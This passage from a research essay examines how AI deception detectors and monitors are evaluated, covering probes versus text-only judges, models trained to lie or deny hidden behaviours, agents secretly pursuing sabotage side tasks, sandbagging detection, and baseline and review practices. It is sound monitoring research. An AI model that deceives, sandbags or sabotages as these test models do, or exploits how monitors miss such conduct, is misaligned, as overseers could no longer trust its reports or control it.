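Results also depend heavily on the wording of the two instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the small model Gemma 2 9B and found that the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in their results. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, the default pair had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A pair about lying under pressure reached 0.697, but the researchers chose it for its score on that same test, so the figure is biased upward. A comparison that includes only one probe with one instruction pair therefore tests very little of what probes can do.

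### What does internal access add?

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measure a probe's value by comparing two monitors, one that reads only the text and one that also sees the probe's score for each token. The difference in their performance is the black-to-white boost. The boosts from existing probes were "weak but encouraging".

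A lie-detection competition in July 2026, Aletheia's Quest, shows why the text-only monitor is such an important baseline. The research group EleutherAI entered one detector that used only text and one that also used the suspect model's internals. The suspects came from three model families and included versions trained to lie. These are the average AUROC values on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus:

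| Detector | Information used | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best probe | Internals | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' prompted judge | Text | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's text-only detector | Text | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's detector with internals | Text and internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The organisers' judge nearly solved Iris, so other methods had little room to improve on it. On Notus it was close to chance, but better prompting raised the AUROC by 0.33. EleutherAI had the judge, a small model (Qwen 3.5 9B), answer the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. The judge then rewrote the reply as a list of plain claims and decided twice whether it was honest or deceptive, with the two options in a different order each time.

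Internal access added only 0.019 to this detector's average. If EleutherAI had compared its final detector only with the organisers' judge, the gain would have been 0.187, and readers might have attributed it to internal access. The 0.019 is not all due to a probe, because the final detector also asks the suspect model whether its reply was honest and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It uses a linear probe only when the transcript includes tool use and the judge finds no checkable claims.

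*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in earlier research, too, access to a model's internals helped less than researchers had hoped when the transcript was enough to determine the answer.

Probes have done better on long agent tasks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which ended in a false statement that the model had enough information to avoid. They then tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task during ordinary computer work. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

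On SHADE-Arena, one of the two test environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor had 0.977. On the other, BashArena, the values were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much larger when both had a false-positive rate of 1%. For the largest Qwen agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a judge based on the model Kimi K3 did.

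The probes had more information than the text monitors, because an agent's activations depend on everything in its context, including the secret instruction. The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt or its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly control for this by labeling steps as harmless until the agent starts the side task, so a probe that merely reacted to the instruction would raise false alarms on those steps.

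### When the transcript contains no answer

Sometimes the same words are a lie from one model and the truth from another. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as making up citations, and to deny it when asked. They compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models that had been told to lie:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
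|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activations when the model answers that question. The last detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. On the models trained to lie, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored lies higher than honest replies fairly often, but the threshold set using ordinary chat didn't suit these models, so its flags were hardly better than guessing.

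A judge that could read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the same models. Cooney and colleagues warn that this comparison favours the judge, because they had used the reasoning to verify that the models were lying. The test therefore excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these hidden behaviours, plus one of their own, without showing the reasoning to the probe. A judge that reads only the denial cannot tell which models are lying, so beating it would mean very little. They included a better baseline, which asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities of an admission and a denial. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe, which was much more complicated.

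### Rules that read nothing

Some baselines need no model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies customer-service agents that stop before finishing a task but reply fluently and show no error message. A monitor may have to detect that the run failed or identify the step where it went wrong.

On three of the test sets, a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one was right in 67% to 96% of cases, while a method based on the agent's activations was right in 12% to 53%. The researchers label the decisive step by replaying the run and finding the first action after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. Most of the failed agents never took such an action. They gave up, and the label defaults to the point where they did. The rule does so well because that point is usually the end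 of the run.

In a set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). The labels for the other 530 were filled in using a convention that the last-step rule matches. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule is right about as often as a random guess.

The convention also makes a judge look worse than it is. Mistral-Small-24B named the labelled step in 41% of failures on one test set. After the researchers told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, that rose to 85%, still slightly below the last-step rule's 88%.

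Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting a method's gain over the best rule that uses only a step's position. To find that rule, an evaluator compares "always first", "always middle" and "always last" on half of the runs, then measures the best one on the other half. On one part of Who&When, a benchmark of failures by groups of agents, published methods were right in 12.5% to 51.6% of cases, while naming the first step every time was right in 15.9%. Some of those methods therefore have real skill, but at least one did worse than always naming the first step, which requires no information about what happened in the run.

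For detecting whether a run failed, the simple rules use its length. These are the AUROC values on 660 runs:

| Detector | All runs | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Text compared with successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Prompted judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Activations compared with successful runs | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

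In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison, the activation method leads step count by only 0.071, with overlapping confidence intervals. They highlight its 0.147 lead over transcript length, which is a weaker baseline. On airline tasks, counting steps does almost as well as reading activations. The activation method has a clear lead only on retail tasks, where failed runs are not much longer than successful ones.

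The prompted judge called 99% of the runs failures. Its accuracy would still be about 90%, because 596 of the 660 runs did fail.

### Detectors of something nearby

A probe can repeat the original fault less visibly if its score tracks something that happened to correlate with deception in the training or test data.

A deception detector can learn to identify which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes to detect sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. These probes used a numerical representation of the text, not the model's activations. They caught 89% of sandbagging cases when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. They could also tell two models' honest answers apart, which a deception detector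 should not be able to do.

The prompts can cause the same problem. In the instruction-pair method, the training label records which instruction the model received, so the probe may learn to detect whether a reply follows instructions. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with personas, such as a flat-earther, that give false answers to factual questions. They first paired each false answer with its persona prompt and each true answer with an ordinary assistant prompt, then put the true answers under the persona prompts as well.

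In a separate test of compliance, the model had to answer a question in square brackets. The wrong answer used the brackets and the right one did not, so a probe for obedience would rank them the wrong way round. These are AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
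| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

DolusChat's training data contain true and false replies to the same prompts, which may be why it still performed well when true and false answers shared a prompt. It still failed the compliance test almost completely. The new probe's training data included examples in which the instruction required a false answer, so its perfect score on that test is unsurprising. Its result on the personas is better evidence, because it was not trained on them.

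It is debatable whether a persona's false answer is a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying by what the ordinary assistant would say, so a probe that follows the persona's beliefs is scored as wrong.

Prompted judges can use shortcuts too. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that a suspect model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then assigned it the same reply to every question, that it did not know the answer. The reply is a lie for half of the questions, but its wording does not show which half. Three judges still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether the judge model could answer each question itself gave an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what the suspect knew, which works only when the two models know similar things.

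### Harmful requests and harmful replies

A model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it, so a probe that detects harmful requests may seem better at predicting harmful behaviour than it is. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and it complies with 30 of the harmful requests and refuses the other 70. A detector that scores every harmful request 1 and every harmless one 0 cannot distinguish the harmful requests the model will refuse from those it will comply with, but its AUROC for predicting unsafe replies is still (100 + 70/2) / 170 = 0.79. With 1,000 harmless requests instead of 100, it would be 0.97.

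*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the difference between detecting harmful requests and predicting unsafe replies in four families of open models. In one example, the model refused a user's request for a graphic description of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave a high score (0.998), while one trained to predict unsafe replies correctly gave a low score (0.069).

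The baseline affected the researchers' results as much as the target did. In one scenario, their original probes scored about 0.4 higher in AUROC than a list of 16 text patterns that detect refusals. Compared with the best safety classifier for each target, the probes scored only 0.018 higher at recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower at predicting unsafe replies. The researchers chose both the probes and the classifiers after seeing the results, so these small differences are rough estimates.

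Probes can predict a model's behaviour when they are trained on examples of it. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict the label of a model's reply from the prompt alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.983 on the full test and 0.973 on harmful requests alone, a test that removes the shortcut in the example above. For the other three models, the AUROC on the full test ranged from 0.889 to 0.938. Language-model judges labelled the replies, so any errors the judges shared would also affect these results.

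### Why labelled deception is scarce

All of these detection rates depend on knowing which cases are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief to achieve something, so the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. These may not be clear from a transcript.

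A model trained to answer incorrectly whenever the user is called Alice does mislead Alice, but it may only have learned to respond to a name, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model that plays a dishonest character may be following the rules of a story. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers could be sincere. A probe that detected only strategic deception would correctly leave these cases unflagged, but a benchmark that labelled them deceptive would count each one as a miss.

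Some researchers label falsehoods instead, meaning statements that the model believes are untrue. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this, mostly with statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, and they estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong. The definition leaves out intent. EleutherAI points to a reply in which a model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. The reply counts as a lie under a definition based on belief, although it could hardly fool anyone.

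Beliefs are also hard to establish. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers need another way to detect what a model believes before they can prove it is lying, so tests can only include lies that are detectable somehow. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions with and without pressure to lie and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 checked the resulting labels with more information, about 25% of them changed.

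Wrong labels limit even a perfect detector's score. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one part of the benchmark Liars' Bench, and the model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all of those labels were wrong and the errors were unrelated to the detector's scores, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2, or about 0.77.

Better labels did not solve the problem of generalisation. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models to recognise lies and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it was between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than prompting the same model, and larger prompted models often did better. A paper that tests only one kind of lie could therefore report a large gain over a prompted judge, even if most of that gain would disappear on another kind.

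### The minimum rows for a detection paper

A paper about detecting deception or hidden failures should include these baselines alongside the new method:

| Row | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Length, number of steps or a fixed position | The score available without reading the content |
| Prompted judge, asked about the exact failure being tested | What the text gives away |
| The model's own answer when asked, scored by its probability | What the model reveals without a trained probe |
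| Linear probe, with the training data chosen on separate cases | What a simple reading of the activations adds |
| The same judge with the probe's score | The gain from internal access |

The judge should see all the text that the new method sees. If the model is closed, the last two rows are "not available", and the third may have to use a plain yes-or-no answer. All rows with an adjustable threshold should have the same false-positive rate. That rate should be measured on honest cases from the setting where the detector will run, because ordinary chat is too easy.

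The test data need controls too. Honest and deceptive replies should come from the same model under the same prompt wherever possible. Researchers should also run every detector on two sets of honest replies, for example from two models or under two prompts. A detector that separates those sets is responding to something other than deception. If the target is unsafe behaviour, they should report the AUROC on harmful requests alone.

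## What review practices catch the problem?

A careful reader can often find a filled-in value without rerunning the experiment. If a table reports a 0% detection rate for an unmonitored model, a reviewer only has to ask which flags were counted. The written rules of the main machine-learning conferences do not prompt reviewers to ask this. No known survey counts how often a baseline lacked the output its score required, though researchers have counted several related faults.

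### How common are faulty comparisons?

In a review of 107 surveys, Liao and colleagues list inadequate baselines as one of four threats to internal validity, which are problems that can make a result wrong even on the benchmark where researchers obtained it. In information retrieval, for example, a 2004 method without a neural network beat all the neural methods developed by 2019. In reinforcement learning, a slightly modified random search outperformed many algorithms that were more complicated on simulated control tasks. The review aimed to classify failures, so it shows that weak baselines occur in many fields but not what share of papers has them.

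Computer security has actual counts, because van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Crimes*, checked 50 papers for 22 faults. The papers appeared in 2010 and 2015 at the field's four leading conferences, and all of them present defences that protect running software from attack. The average paper had five faults, counting points that it left unclear, and only one paper had none. Three of the faults concern comparisons or error rates:

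| Fault | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| No proper baseline | 3 of 16 papers | 9 of 34 papers |
| Unfair benchmarking of competitors | 0 of 2 | 4 of 13 |
| False positives or negatives not tested | 3 of 5 | 3 of 14 |

The totals differ because some faults could not apply to every paper. For example, only 13 of the 2015 papers could have treated a competitor unfairly.

The "no proper baseline" row counts altered baselines, not missing outputs. Researchers measure how much a defence slows a program down by comparing the program's running time with and without it. The undefended program is the right baseline because anyone can time it. Altering that program, for instance by building in part of what the defence needs, hides some of the slowdown.

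The closest thing to a count for machine learning comes from Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, who checked whether 121 papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference contained every step needed to conclude that their new methods work. Only 9% reported an uninformed baseline (a stand-in for guessing), 55% reported a state-of-the-art baseline, and only 3% made a formal statistical comparison between methods.

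An invented score is harder to notice when a paper leaves out an uninformed baseline. But Király and colleagues recorded only whether a baseline result was present. They deliberately did not check whether each experiment was set up properly, so they would have counted a baseline with an invented score as present.

### What the rules ask

Three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, published instructions for their 2026 reviewers. Authors who submit to the first of these also complete NeurIPS's *paper information checklist*. *REFORMS* is a set of recommendations for scientists in any field who use machine learning. These are the most relevant items:

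| Rules | Wording | What it would most directly catch |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, author checklist | "Claims in the paper should match theoretical and experimental results" | Overstated claims |
| NeurIPS, main track | "Are claims well supported" | Weak evidence of any kind |
| NeurIPS, competitions | "Are baselines available and credible?" | Absent or weak baselines |
| ICML | "checking whether empirical claims do indeed follow from empirical results" | Overstated claims |
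| ICLR | "Does the paper support the claims?" | Weak evidence of any kind |
| *REFORMS* | "Appropriate baselines" | Absent or weak baselines |

None of these items would reliably catch a missing output. The unmonitored model in the invented table is an available baseline, and the claim that the monitor raises the detection rate from 0% to 90% follows from the numbers. To object, a reviewer has to question whether the 0% is a result.

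Review rules cover missing or badly tuned baselines better than baselines that cannot produce the measured quantity. In one of ICLR's two sample reviews, the reviewer suspects that a competing method did worse only because it had not been tuned for two of the tasks, and objects that one experiment used the same step size, a training setting, for every method. ICML's form for ordinary papers does not mention baselines, and NeurIPS mentions baseline methods only in its advice on papers that address a specific real-world need.

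Two other items come closer to catching the problem. NeurIPS asks reviewers in its track for papers on evaluations and datasets to "reflect on the evaluative claims made by the authors". A reviewer who did that for each column of a table would soon notice the problem with the unmonitored model. *REFORMS* also has a "Missingness" item about gaps in the dataset. Asking about gaps in a method's outputs as well would expose most filled-in values. Adding one line to an author checklist would be enough: "For each baseline and metric, state which output you scored and what value you used if there was none."

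It is uncertain whether authors would act on a published list of faults. Van der Kouwe and colleagues took much of their list from a web page that their co-author Gernot Heiser had published in 2010. In the papers from 2010, 30% of the possible faults were present or could not be ruled out, and the share was the same in the papers from 2015.

*REFORMS* cites a more hopeful case from education research. Peugh and Enders (2004) detected missing data in 16% of the published studies they reviewed from 1999 and 42% of those from 2003. The share rose because authors started reporting missing data after an American Psychological Association task force recommended it. When authors did not report missing data, Peugh and Enders could sometimes infer it from statistics that did not match the stated sample size.

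### A review that asked for the right comparisons

The Journal of High School Science (2026) published the full correspondence between a reviewer and Rafael-Petrut Gardos about a paper Gardos wrote on detecting political deepfakes. Gardos used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several runs of a neural network with random units switched off, and treated the variation between runs as a measure of uncertainty. The draft reported that this method's predictions were more trustworthy than the ordinary network's.

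The reviewer's first comment was that the improvement might come from the random noise alone. To find out, the reviewer asked for three things:

- a comparison with a single noisy run, which would show whether averaging many runs matters
- a comparison with an ensemble or with temperature scaling
- the AUROC of the uncertainty for telling wrong predictions from right ones.

The ordinary network gives a probability for every image, so Gardos's baseline did produce the required output. The draft's problem was that it left out alternatives that need little compute. But the same requests would also reveal a baseline that reports 100% confidence every time.

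The reviewer concluded from the new results that dropout improved calibration only slightly, and not significantly, while making uncertainty a worse guide to errors. Gardos then showed that among predictions with about 90% confidence, the more uncertain ones were wrong more often. The reviewer was not convinced and called the paper "a careful negative result dressed up as a conditional insight".

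Finally, the reviewer asked Gardos to repeat the test in four confidence bands, with four ways of separating high from low uncertainty. A consistent effect appeared only in the highest band, from 85% to 95%, and it was modest. Gardos rewrote the conclusions to reflect this, and the reviewer accepted the paper.

### Five checks

Reviewers can make the first two of these checks using only the paper. The third requires the scoring program, and the last two require something from the authors.

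For each column in a results table, a reviewer can identify the baseline output it was computed from. SafetyDrift counted the flags its keyword monitor raised. The no-monitor row has no such output, so both of its zeros were filled in rather than measured. The check also works on less obvious columns. In the MI9 comparison, two recording tools received causal-chain scores even though they apparently had no reasoning events to trace.

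A reviewer can check whether a baseline's calibration scores follow from its accuracy alone. If the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, as they did for RLVR on HotpotQA, the reviewer should ask for a histogram of the confidences and an explanation of where they came from. The check is weak when accuracy is close to 100%, because the error rate, the ECE and the Brier score are then all close to zero for any confident model.

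Similar arithmetic can show that the numbers in a row do not belong together. Suppose a detector flags a share d of the fake images and a share f of the real ones at some threshold. Take a random pair of one fake and one real image. If the fake scores above the threshold and the real image below it, the pair is in the right order, and this happens with probability d(1 − f). If the fake is below and the real image above, the pair is in the wrong order, with probability f(1 − d). The AUROC must therefore lie between these limits:

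d(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − d).

A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images has an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. Gardos's draft reported an AUROC of about 0.396 for one network next to a table of verdicts that implied near-perfect accuracy. The reviewer noticed this contradiction and found that some counts were larger than the test set. In the revision, Gardos calculated both results from the same 600 images with the same definition of a positive case. The reviewer later described the AUROC as about 0.99.

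If a baseline never flags anything, d and f are both zero, and these limits allow any AUROC from 0 to 1.

Score an empty or constant submission. Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026), in *BIABench*, did this for a benchmark in which AI agents analyse microscope images from 16 published studies. Each agent gets an outcome score, which compares its files with the correct results, and a process score, for which a language model applies a checklist to the agent's code, figures and reports. Pan and colleagues put three artificial submissions through the same scoring program:

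| Submission | Outcome score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct results | About 1 on all 15 tasks that have a file of correct results | Not reported |
| An empty folder | 0 on all 16 tasks | Judge could not assess any item on 12 tasks, and at most 8 items on the other 4 |
| A report describing a complete analysis, with no result files | 0 on all 16 tasks | None, because the judge found no evidence for any item |

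The first submission shows that a perfect agent can get full marks, and the other two show what an agent scores without doing any analysis. The report without results is a particularly good test because a less careful judge might have given it credit for describing the right steps.

The zeros in this table are fair because the task is to produce the files, and an agent that delivers none has failed. Zero flagged transcripts would not be a fair score for an unmonitored model, because flagging transcripts was never its task.

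The same test would take a few minutes for the invented monitor. The team could give its scoring program a file with 200 "harmless" verdicts, then one with 200 "harmful" verdicts, and then no file. If the program returns a detection rate of 0% for the missing file instead of an error, it is filling in missing values. The equivalent test for a calibration metric is to score a file of answers with every confidence deleted.

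Pan and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of missing result. They keep separate counts of runs that ended without a result, crashed, or were refused by the model provider's safety filter. When an agent does not report its use of words or tools, they mark the figure as unavailable so that "a missing count is never read as zero".

Two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran into the safety filter on all three attempts at a task about the virus that causes COVID-19, and Pan and colleagues left those runs out of the averages. Counting them as zero would lower Claude Code's average outcome score from 0.65 to 0.61 and Codex's from 0.64 to 0.60. Both would still be ahead of the next agent, at 0.58.

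Reviewers can ask for the estimator that produces the missing quantity with the least computation. This is usually a prompted judge for a model with no monitor, and the answer probability or a stated confidence for a model that gives no confidence. In the deepfake review, it was the single noisy run, which takes a twentieth of the computation of the 20 runs that Gardos averaged.

Reviewers can check whether each claim matches the comparison behind it. Claims that a system can now do something, that it does it better, and that it makes deployment safer each need different evidence. Authors who cannot add an experiment can still narrow the claim. The invented team could replace "raises detection from 0% to 90%" with "detects 90% of harmful transcripts at an 8% false-positive rate". Once it has run the ordinary chatbot, it can add "six points more than a prompted chatbot". Gardos narrowed the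 paper's title after the reviewer objected that it presented uncertainty as useful everywhere, and the published title begins with "Conditional".

### Can AI reviewers do this?

AI reviewers are a doubtful safeguard on the evidence so far. *BadScientist* (2025), which tests language-model reviewers on fabricated papers, cites earlier findings that such reviewers miss critical flaws. However, it used o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 as reviewers, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026, and fabrication is a different problem from an unsound baseline. It is therefore unclear how well current models would notice that a baseline cannot produce the measured quantity.

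Conference rules also limit what reviewers may ask an AI to do. NeurIPS bans language models from reviewing in its evaluations and datasets track. ICML has two policies, and both forbid reviewers from having a model write a review. According to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, an account by one of the people who oversee reviews, even the more permissive policy forbids asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. An ICML reviewer therefore could not ask a model whether the baselines are sound.

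Much of this checking does not require a language model. A short script can flag every row of a results table where the ECE and the Brier score equal the error rate, or where the AUROC lies outside its limits. Authors can run the same script before they submit. ICML also lets them use AI tools to prepare their papers as long as they take responsibility for the content.

### What the checks cost

The first two checks take authors almost no effort, and scoring an empty file takes only a little more. The cost of adding a new baseline varies much more. A base-rate constant is almost free, a prompted judge for a few hundred transcripts needs one prompt and a few hundred calls to a model, and an ensemble of large models is more than most academic groups could afford.

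Time, as well as money, limits which baselines authors can add during review. NeurIPS gave authors five days in July 2026 to write their first response to reviews. That is enough time to add a rescaling or a prompted judge, but not to retrain a large model. ICML scheduled two weeks for discussion and limited each message to 5,000 characters. ICLR allowed about three weeks and tells reviewers that new experiments should be limited in scope and should validate results already in the paper.

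A journal can ask for much more, as the deepfake review shows. Gardos answered 18 numbered comments over four rounds, retrained all the networks and added more than ten analyses. Several of these, such as tests of image resolution and compression, were unrelated to the choice of baseline. The paper became much more accurate about what its method could do, but making the same demands of every submission would delay a lot of sound work.

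Adding baselines does not always make a comparison fairer. If a reviewer insists on another baseline and the researchers have only a few days to set it up, they may run it with poor settings or reduce its outputs to an unsuitable format, and readers then cannot trust the added result.

Reviewers can avoid this by asking for a specific row in the results table and saying what they would conclude from it. ICML suggests about three to five questions per review, limited to those whose answers would probably change the reviewer's evaluation. "How would a prompted judge do on the same transcripts?" meets that standard if the paper claims to beat existing monitors, unlike "Please compare with more methods." ICLR tells reviewers that a paper does not need state-of-the-art results, and that authors need not compare against papers published in the two months before the deadline.

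Writing "not applicable" for the unmonitored model is correct, but it makes the table look less complete than a zero would. If reviewers count that as a weakness, the next team has a reason to enter a number instead. ICML and NeurIPS both ask reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, and a cell marked "not applicable" is a good place to apply that rule.
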